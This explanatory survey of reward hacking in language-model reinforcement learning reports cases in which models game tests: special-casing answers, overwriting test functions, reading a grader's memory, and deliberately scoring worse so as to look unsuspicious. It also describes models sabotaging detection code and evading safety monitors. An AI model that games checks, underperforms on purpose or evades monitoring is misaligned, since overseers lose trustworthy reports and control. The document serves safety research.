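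In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the contributions statistically, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. This suggests about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. But that half combines the effects of reinforcement learning, imitation and longer thinking, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading labs' closed models.

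The timing of past accelerations doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents that help with AI development, but the same acceleration would be expected if Anthropic simply started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, a possibility raised in the pseudonymous writer's long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024).

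To separate the effects of more reinforcement learning from those of longer thinking, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model's reinforcement learning used and how well the model does when it thinks for a fixed time. Even then, they would struggle to distinguish the effects of better training tasks from those of better update rules, since labs usually change both between models.

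## Do automatically checked rewards prevent reward hacking?

Automatic checks remove the errors of a learned reward model, but they don't prevent reward hacking. A check compares a result with something a person wrote, such as an answer or a set of tests, and a policy can sometimes pass it without doing the task. Language models have learned to do this in experiments and in the training of commercial models.

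### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, the project's first model, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, without an imitation stage. For maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against tests. The model also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer.

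DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model on these tasks because it expected the policy to learn to exploit one during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take extra computing and complicate the process. The two reasons are connected, since a reward model needs regular updates to stay reliable as the policy changes, while a program that compares each answer with the known correct one stays reliable without them.

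DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. In principle, this helps with credit assignment. DeepSeek listed the trial among its unsuccessful attempts and described three problems:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps.
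- A learned model of step quality leads to reward hacking, and retraining it costs more.

The step scores were useful for choosing among finished answers, but DeepSeek judged that the benefit did not justify the extra computing during training.

DeepSeek used reward models to train the final R1 model on general requests, which have no answer to check. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

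Automatic checks also made much larger training runs practical. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that current training uses about a million environments and that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. One model, Beam, went through more than 100 million episodes in four weeks, which is more than any group of human judges could score. But each environment needs its own scoring procedure, and any of these can contain a mistake.

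### What a test suite leaves out

Suppose a developer wants a function that tells whether a whole number is prime. The developer writes five tests. The function should return True for 2, 7 and 31, and False for 9 and 15. A model submits this:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (2, 7, 31)
```

The function passes every test and earns the full reward, but it correctly identifies only three primes and gives the wrong answer for all the others, including 3, 5 and 11.

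The same tests also miss an unintentional mistake. Suppose another function meant to identify primes accepts 2 but rejects every other number divisible by 2, 3 or 5. It wrongly rejects 3 and 5, and wrongly accepts 1, 49, 77 and 91.

| What the function does | Tests passed | Right answers for 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every possible divisor | 5 of 5 | 100 |
| Accepts 2, then checks only for factors 2, 3 and 5 | 5 of 5 | 94 |
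| Recognises only 2, 7 and 31 | 5 of 5 | 78 |

All three functions earn the same reward, so the policy gradient reinforces them equally. The reward measures exactly what the developer specified, which is whether the function gives the right answer for five numbers. It contains no random error or human misjudgement.

More tests would help. If the developer added 20 secret tests with numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, the special-cased function would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. The function with the honest mistake would still pass all of them about 29% of the time. But secret tests don't help if the submitted code can interfere with the program that runs them.

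*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The group wrote a flawed checker for each kind and a secure checker for comparison. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the checker computes the expected output from the same data that it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change that data to a case with a known answer.

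The difference between the flawed checker's reward and the secure checker's reward is only a rough measure of how much a model is reward hacking. EleutherAI found that much of the difference in one training run came from genuine attempts at the task that had bugs the flawed checker missed.

A yes-or-no reward can also be hacked. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then used a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or presenting conclusions it had not established.

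### Why hard tasks favour cheating

If honest work and cheating both always pass, training does not favor cheating. Cheating becomes more common when honest attempts often fail. Suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000 at first, and cheating always passes. In each round of training, the model makes many attempts and is trained to imitate the ones that passed. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1 divided by the honest pass rate.

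| Honest pass rate | Increase in the odds of cheating per round | Rounds until at least half of attempts cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 times | 31 |
| 20% | 5 times | 5 |
| 5% | 20 times | 3 |
| 0% | no honest successes | 1 |

The calculation keeps the honest pass rate fixed and assumes that each round includes enough attempts to contain some cheating. In practice, a model gets better at honest work as it trains, and it may master an easy task long before cheating becomes common. On an impossible task, no honest attempt can pass, so the model can learn only to cheat.

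Broken tasks are therefore dangerous as well as wasteful. A wrong answer key or a missing file can make a task impossible to solve honestly, and then the model can earn reward only by exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

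Models can find such flaws on their own. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated its own work. Without being told to, models often learned to exploit these loopholes to raise their reward.

### How often do finished models cheat?

In June 2025, the research group METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which measured how often OpenAI's o3 cheated on two sets of tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of attempts on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in 30.4% of attempts on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. METR thought part of the difference arose because RE-Bench tasks let the model read the scoring code.

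In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the memory of the running scoring program for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR described this kind of behaviour to o3 and asked whether it matched what the user wanted, its answer was no all ten times. The model could apparently recognise the intended task, so clearer instructions might not have prevented the cheating.

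These two figures from one model show that a cheating rate depends heavily on the test. The newest results come from several different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

- **METR's agent test, GPT-5.6 Sol.** METR tested this OpenAI model before its release in July 2026. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, METR recorded the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.
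- **Apollo Research's data-labelling test, GPT-6 Astra.** Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2026 that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Anthropic's monitor of training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8.** This monitor reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. It found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes in which the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. Being aware of a grader is not the same as cheating, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model cheated.

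Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In 41% to 51% of samples, the output mentioned that the model might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for testing.

Detection can also fail because a model hides what it did. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Checking only for implausibly high scores would miss this.

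But reward hacking still occurs. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the documents published with recent frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, show that these models reward hack.

### Three days of training undone

Developers can see cheating develop during training, before they test the finished model. Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of this on 31 August 2026.

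In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding one disclaimer after another to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, which undid three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

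Inspecting each environment separately isn't enough, because a habit learned in one can spread to others. The habit of writing notes to the reviewer began where a reviewer was part of the task, then spread to environments that may not have had that flaw.

Anthropic had been building tools to detect such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's reward hacking only late in training. By spring 2026, it was creating environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged, and people couldn't fix problems as fast as new ones arrived. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally based rewards on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it was doing.

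In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, introduced a standard specification for rewards and environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

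The 10% figure counts environments with ordinary faults as well as those where models had cheated. Ordinary faults still matter, because a task that nobody can solve honestly rewards only cheating. The figure also leaves out flaws that the reviews missed. Anthropic says that some flawed environments escaped detection and that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

### Does cheating lead to other misbehaviour?

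A model that special-cases a test produces bad code, which is mostly a quality problem. But two experiments at Anthropic suggest that learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, which would make cheating a safety problem.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. One exploit was to end the testing program early with a code that means success, so that tests that would have failed never ran.

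The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. It sometimes reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who described malicious plans, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The researchers had not trained it to do any of this. Ordinary safety training with human feedback made its behaviour look good in chat-style conversations, but it continued to misbehave on agent tasks.

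*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found a weaker version of the effect outside Anthropic, using open models. Some training runs on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model produced broader misbehaviour. The most serious examples came from models that learned about the exploits from a prompt, but some models that learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall.

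The second Anthropic experiment was closer to an ordinary training run. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a model of the same class as Claude Opus that researchers trained on 80 production environments. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found others that could be exploited.

After training, Hacker-Opus would do harmful things for a high score. In simulated security tests, where another language model generated the results of every command, it attacked computer systems to get the correct answers. It would also interfere with the function that computed its reward, give advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward that advice, and keep trying to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Before that training, the model never carried out an unauthorised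 attack in the same simulations.

Hacker-Opus mostly behaved well and appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not earn a high reward. The team found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current episode. One researcher wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the model was misaligned.

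The two experiments therefore found different kinds of harmful behavior. The 2025 model sometimes acted on harmful goals unrelated to a score, while the 2026 model seemed to aim for a high score and did harm when that would raise it. The models and their training differed in too many ways to identify why the behavior differed.

Neither result shows how a normal commercial model behaves, because the researchers deliberately chose environments where cheating worked. Real training mixes such environments with many sound ones and adds training meant to produce good behaviour. When Anthropic ran the same simulations on several of its public models, none misbehaved to the same degree. The company thinks its work on training environments is a major reason, and also found that training on alignment tasks can substantially reduce reward hacking. The comparison fits that explanation, but the models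 differed in other ways too, so it can't isolate the effect of cleaner environments.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Hacker-Opus behaved well when good behaviour earned the reward. This is typical of *reward-seeking*, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, since a model can reward hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering a grader. A reward-seeking model can also do good work without exploiting any flaw if the grader rewards only good work.

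A model that pursues reward and one that pursues the user's goals look identical as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, because a model can act on a belief that it doesn't write down. In tests of two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found that the models discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%.

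The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what the model believed about the grader and measured whether its behaviour changed. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company style guides and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. They didn't put the belief in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded to it, so the model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

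In early trials, giving the model one belief at a time made the results almost useless, because the model's motive was unclear. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model starts to write more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users want the same thing and be trying to help them.

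The team therefore made two copies of the model and gave them opposite pairs of beliefs:

- In the first copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
- In the second copy, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if the model ignores both preferences and negative if it follows the users' preference. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out of the gap.

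When the team averaged results over many tasks, it compared odds instead of percentages, which keeps a strong effect from looking small just because the behaviour was already common. A rise from 90% to 99% is 9 points, but it multiplies the odds by 11, from 9:1 to 99:1. A rise from 50% to 59% is also 9 points but multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

To test the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

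They then applied it to several versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run designed to improve capabilities, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

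The clearest result came from a test of honesty in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. In one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
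|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test that made the grader's preference for honesty obvious would therefore have ranked the late version higher, even though its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

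Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its normal level, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The method also connects reward hacking with reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. That version's average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Redwood had trained a version of Kimi K2.5 in the same way, but its gap changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned reward hacking less strongly.

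These results come mainly from coding tasks, and the upward trend in o3 was stronger in some tests than in others. The researchers could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents made the grader more persuasive. They tested versions of o3 from before safety training, so the results do not show how strongly the released model sought reward.

### Models that were slow to learn

When EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on its exploitable coding problems, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew five times more slowly than the reward. To encourage cheating, the researchers tried different mixes of exploits, different training settings and letting the model revise its first attempt. Only explicitly telling the models to look for exploits worked well, and the team considered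 that too unlike normal training.

EleutherAI then used imitation instead to compare models, training them on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (20 billion) both found about 35% of them. When the prompt didn't ask for them, gpt-oss still cheated in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in less than 5%.

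The two models were about equally able to cheat, but one did so more readily without being asked. A model's ability to find exploits is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from an exploitable environment. Even so, a rare exploit would have far more chances to appear in a commercial training run with 100 million episodes than it did in EleutherAI's experiments.

Reward-seeking also seems to vary between models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Training on automatic checks therefore doesn't always make a model seek reward, though one small replication isn't enough to determine whether the difference comes from the model, the amount of training or the tasks.

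*Physics of RL* offers one possible explanation. It uses a simplified mathematical model to compare learning habits specific to each task with reasoning about what will be rewarded, or reward-seeking. A habit learned in one environment may be useless in the next, while reward-seeking can help in all of them. In this model, more varied training favours reward-seeking, even if it starts out very rare. The o3 and Olmo results are compatible with this explanation, but neither study tested it by changing how varied the training was.

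### Measuring the pressure behind a behaviour

To explain why one model learns to cheat and another doesn't, researchers need to know which parts of training make a behaviour more common. On 3 December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring this. A *trait* is any feature of a model's behaviour whose frequency can change during training. Earlier debates about why traits spread had relied mostly on qualitative arguments. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the framework describes quantitatively what makes traits spread, and the team has verified it on several reinforcement learning setups.

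The policy gradient shows what such a pressure looks like in the simplest case. Suppose a share q of a model's answers to one prompt has some trait, such as a note to a reviewer. Let m₁ be the average reward of answers with the trait and m₀ the average reward of those without it. If training could adjust the probability of each answer separately, the share would initially change at a rate proportional to

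q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)

If 10% of answers contain a note, and these pass 55% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time, the pressure is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045. If both kinds pass equally often, the pressure is zero. It is also close to zero if the trait is extremely rare, even if answers with the trait pass much more often, which may partly explain why Qwen learned to cheat so slowly.

The formula misses two things about real models. The notes might not cause the higher pass rate, since the model might write them mainly when it has worked carefully. An update on one task also changes the weights the model uses for every other task. Mythos Preview began writing to reviewers on tasks that had no reviewer, where the notes may have earned no reward. To find the source of that habit, Anthropic would have had to measure how training in one environment changed behaviour in another, as well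 as which answers each environment rewarded.

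## Can training need fewer attempts without inviting more reward hacking?

A model learns slowly from a reward for the final result, because each attempt produces only one number. The obvious remedy is to reward other things along the way. Yang and colleagues list rewards that developers have added for an answer's length, format, style, grammar and progress towards a solution. The model can learn from these rewards before it can solve the task, but each one is also another proxy that it can exploit.

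Suppose a model gets 1 point for solving a maths problem correctly, and the developer adds 0.05 points for every sentence that checks earlier work. Careful solutions with two checks each that are right 30% of the time average 0.4 points. Solutions padded with 20 empty checks each that are right only 10% of the time average 1.1. Yang and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, where a model learns to use the transition words and logical markers of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully.

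A single exact reward for the result gives a model less to exploit and leaves it free to find good strategies that nobody planned, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Learning is slower, but some training methods partly avoid this trade-off by getting more out of each attempt without adding a new reward.

### Extra reward that cannot change the best policy

One kind of extra reward comes with a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It might be an estimate of how close the position is to success. Moving from position s to position s′ then earns an extra

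F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later.

If γ is 1, moving from a potential of 0 to 5 earns 5 points and going back loses 5, so a loop earns nothing. Over a whole episode, the potentials in between cancel, and the extra reward adds up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). Designers set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, so the total is −Φ(start), whatever the policy did along the way. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The potentials in between also cancel with discounting.

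In an early experiment without this safeguard, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in loops and collect the reward repeatedly. With a potential, riding away from the goal would have subtracted as much reward as riding towards it added. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can change which policy is best, unless the designers can rely on further assumptions about the task.

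For language models, keeping this guarantee means losing most of the benefit. The usual policy gradient multiplies every token's update by the same R − b, where R is the answer's total reward and b is a baseline. Potentials add the same constant to R for every answer to a prompt, and the baseline subtracts it, so the update does not change. Training can instead credit each token only with the rewards that come after it. The potential then acts as a separate baseline for each position, which reduces noise but leaves the average update the same.

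Potentials can do more for methods such as DQN, which estimate the future reward of each action. Wiewiora (2003) proves that these methods make the same updates with potential-based rewards as they would without them if their initial estimates came from the potential. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as good initial estimates, but it cannot fix a flawed original reward, so if replacing the tests was the best policy before, it remains the best policy.

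In robotics, most successful projects have used simpler shaped rewards without the guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*.

### Scoring steps and written criteria

Process reward models help with credit assignment by scoring each step. In the 20-decision task, that would cut the attempts needed from about 76 to one. But reliable scores are hard to get. People can label the steps, as they did for the PRM800K dataset, but this takes a lot of work.

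Developers can also estimate a step's quality by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. If six of eight completions are right after step three but only one of eight is right after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 completions, so the method saves attempts only if the reward model trained on these labels scores many more solutions than were needed to train it. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

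If training adds up step scores, a policy can earn more by padding its solutions. A solution with ten good steps scored 0.9 each earns 9 points, while one padded to 30 mediocre steps scored 0.6 each earns 18. Yang and colleagues review research that found adding scores to be a primary cause of reward hacking with step scores. Using the lowest score among the remaining steps instead substantially reduced the problem. The good solution would then get 0.9 and the padded one 0.6. This removes the reward for padding, but a policy can still learn to produce bad steps that the reward model overrates, which was one reason DeepSeek gave up on step rewards.

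Written criteria, or *rubrics*, allow partial credit on tasks that have no answer key. A language model judge checks each answer against the criteria. For an explanation of opportunity cost, the criteria might require a definition, an example, the alternative given up, and a distinction between opportunity cost and price.

Suppose each answer has a 50% chance of meeting each of these four criteria, independently of the others. If training rewards only answers that meet all four, 6.25% of answers pass, and about 36% of groups of 16 contain no passing answer and so provide no training signal. If each criterion is worth a quarter of a point, almost every group contains answers with different scores.

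The policy can score well by exploiting the judge's errors or by meeting the criteria without giving a good explanation. Yang and colleagues note that language-model judges can favour longer answers or answers in a particular position, and are less reliable on complex factual questions. Even a judge that makes no errors can reward text that meets the criteria without improving the explanation, such as Claude Mythos Preview's repeated disclaimers.

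### Reusing old answers

The policy gradient needs fresh answers because each update makes the old ones less useful. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replaced it with a method called OAPL, which can learn from answers that an older version of the model wrote. It starts from the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty, but measures the penalty from μ, the version that wrote the answers. Rearranging that solution gives a target for each answer:

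β log(π(y|x) / μ(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) = β log(average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the group of answers)

Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the first equation. Suppose β is 1 and one of eight answers is right. V is then about 0.19, so the target is 0.81 for the right answer and −0.19 for each wrong one. The model meets these targets when the right answer is 2.24 times as likely as it was under μ and each wrong answer is 0.82 times as likely. The targets stay fixed as the model changes, so it can train on the same answers repeatedly without being pushed ever further in the same direction.

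In a programming experiment, OAPL trained a 14-billion-parameter model on answers from a version of it up to about 400 updates old. The trained model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which another team had trained from the same starting model with a variant of GRPO. OAPL needed about 200,000 answers and DeepCoder about 650,000, or about 580,000 if each DeepCoder answer generated under a lower length limit counts as half. The comparison may still be biased towards OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four saved versions and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

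They also compared OAPL with GRPO by training a 4-billion-parameter model on competition maths. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of test problems, although it trained on answers up to 50 updates old and GRPO on answers at most one update old. OAPL also kept the model's output more varied. Unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments, both methods improved on the base model even with 256 tries per problem.

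These results concern accuracy, not reward hacking. In principle, reusing answers adds no new proxy, and generating fewer of them makes a rare exploit less likely to appear. If an exploit appears on average once in 500,000 answers, a run of 650,000 has about a 73% chance of containing it, and a run of 200,000 has about a 33% chance. But once an exploit is among the stored answers, the model may train on it many times. Developers can reduce that risk by inspecting a fixed batch before training on it, which is harder when new answers arrive continuously.

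### Learning from a stronger model

In *on-policy distillation*, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every token in it. A common reward for each token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +0.69. An answer of 5,000 tokens therefore provides 5,000 rewards instead of one. Unlike ordinary imitation, the method also corrects the student in situations that result from its own mistakes.

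The saving depends on having a better model, which must itself be trained first. The student also learns to match the teacher even when the teacher cheats, so it can learn to cheat too. Results from ordinary imitation support this concern. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed cheating examples from the data that a 7-billion-parameter model imitated before reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loopholes were still there.

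The token rewards may also be exploitable. Suppose the student's average loss is 0.05 per token, or 50 over a 1,000-token answer. Starting to repeat one phrase forever might add 10 to the loss at first and almost nothing afterwards, because both models can predict the repetition. If training credits a token with all the rewards that follow it, repetition scores better than an honest attempt. Crediting each token only with its own reward avoids this.

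### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Pass-or-fail verdicts provide the most information when a model passes about half the time, so developers can save attempts by choosing tasks near that rate. In their programming experiment, Ritter and colleagues simply filtered out every problem that the model had failed in all eight attempts.

Developers can also make a hard task easier by starting the model partway through a solution. In the 20-decision task, a policy that gets each decision right half the time succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts. If it starts with the first 15 decisions already made correctly, it succeeds once in 32. Once it has learned the last five, developers can start it earlier in the solution. Yang and colleagues classify both approaches as *curriculum learning*, and neither requires a new reward.

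Choosing tasks by pass rate can still increase reward hacking. A task that is impossible to solve honestly has a pass rate near zero at first, so the filter removes it. But if the model has learned to cheat on other tasks and cheats successfully in half its attempts at this one, the pass rate is 50% and the task looks ideal for training. Checking a sample of the successful attempts would help distinguish a broken task from one of medium difficulty.

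### Repairing environments and stopping early

The most direct remedy for reward hacking is to fix the flaw that the model exploits. *Steering RL Training* (2025) measured the effect of a single loophole on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model programming problems and told it in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its code. The loophole, which they had built in deliberately, let the model replace that function with its own version.

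Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of answers. After 200 updates, it cheated in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% it replaced the test function even though its solution was right. When the researchers trained it on the same problems without the loophole, it cheated in about 0%.

Repairing broken tasks also saves the attempts a model would waste on them. The work mainly takes people's time, as Anthropic's month-long freeze showed, and reviewers can repair only the flaws they find.

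Another option is to stop training before cheating takes over, which happened after about 80 to 100 updates in the same experiment. Stopping at update 80 would have cut 60% of the planned training, along with whatever the model would have learned without cheating in that time. As with over-optimised reward models, developers could not have told from the reward when to stop, so they would need an independent measure of quality. The researchers tested other remedies but not early stopping.

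### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A *monitor* is a program or model that checks each answer for cheating. The researchers used it in two ways. With a penalty, they subtracted as much reward from a flagged answer as a correct solution earned. With screening, they removed flagged answers from the update. They ran each version three times.

With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained either way solved slightly more problems than the model trained without the loophole. Some cheating remained under screening because the model could still earn reward for a right answer that also replaced the tests. Rewarding those answers led the model to replace the tests more often, which made real cheating more likely.

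Weaker monitors still helped, but the results varied:

- **A perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed.** With penalties, one of three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%.
- **A probe**, which reads the model's internal activity. It was right about 80% of the time during training. With penalties, cheating stayed at 0%, but with screening, one run learned to cheat.
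- **A language-model judge.** It was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of cheating. Penalties still gave protection, while two of three screening runs learned to cheat.

The monitor's overall accuracy therefore did not predict whether the model would cheat in a given run. The judge's many false alarms encouraged cheating less than missed cases would have. But they did harm learning, and models trained with less accurate monitors were generally worse at programming. At the same accuracy, penalties reduced problem-solving performance by about 2.3 percentage points more than screening did.

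The penalty also has to be large enough that cheating scores worse than honest attempts. Suppose a cheating answer earns 1 point, and the monitor catches 90% of cheating and subtracts 1 point each time. Cheating then averages 0.1 points. If honest attempts at a hard problem pass only 5% of the time, they average 0.05, so cheating still scores higher. Doubling the penalty would lower the average for cheating to −0.8, but it would also double the points lost to each false alarm.

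When screening removes many answers from a batch, the cheating answers it misses have a larger influence on each update. This happened in one run, where the monitor eventually flagged more than half the answers.

*Countdown-Code* found that penalties also kept cheating below 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Larger penalties worked better, and performance on the real task kept improving.

But training against an imperfect monitor can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites evidence that such training sometimes produces honesty and sometimes hidden misbehaviour. A low rate of flagged answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped misbehaving.

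### Giving permission to cheat during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that it may, or even should, exploit the tests. They remove this instruction before using the model. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked, rather than in general. The method requires no monitor during training.

In *Steering RL Training*, the results ranged from little cheating to the model learning the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation brought cheating below 20%, but performance on the real task fell early in training and only partly recovered. A likely reason is that a model told to exploit the tests spends many of its attempts cheating instead of practising the task.

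MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same method for a different purpose. It prevented broader misbehaviour in a model that had learned to cheat. This could be useful even when the cheating continues.

### Confining cheating to removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a monitor without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, keeps the original weights fixed and adds two sets of new ones, called *retain* and *forget*. Both sets are active while the model attempts the task. Training then works as follows:

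1. If the monitor doesn't flag an answer, the update changes both sets.
2. If the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the forget set, at double strength.
3. In a separate environment without known loopholes, the model also practises with only the retain set active.
4. After training, the developers delete the forget set.

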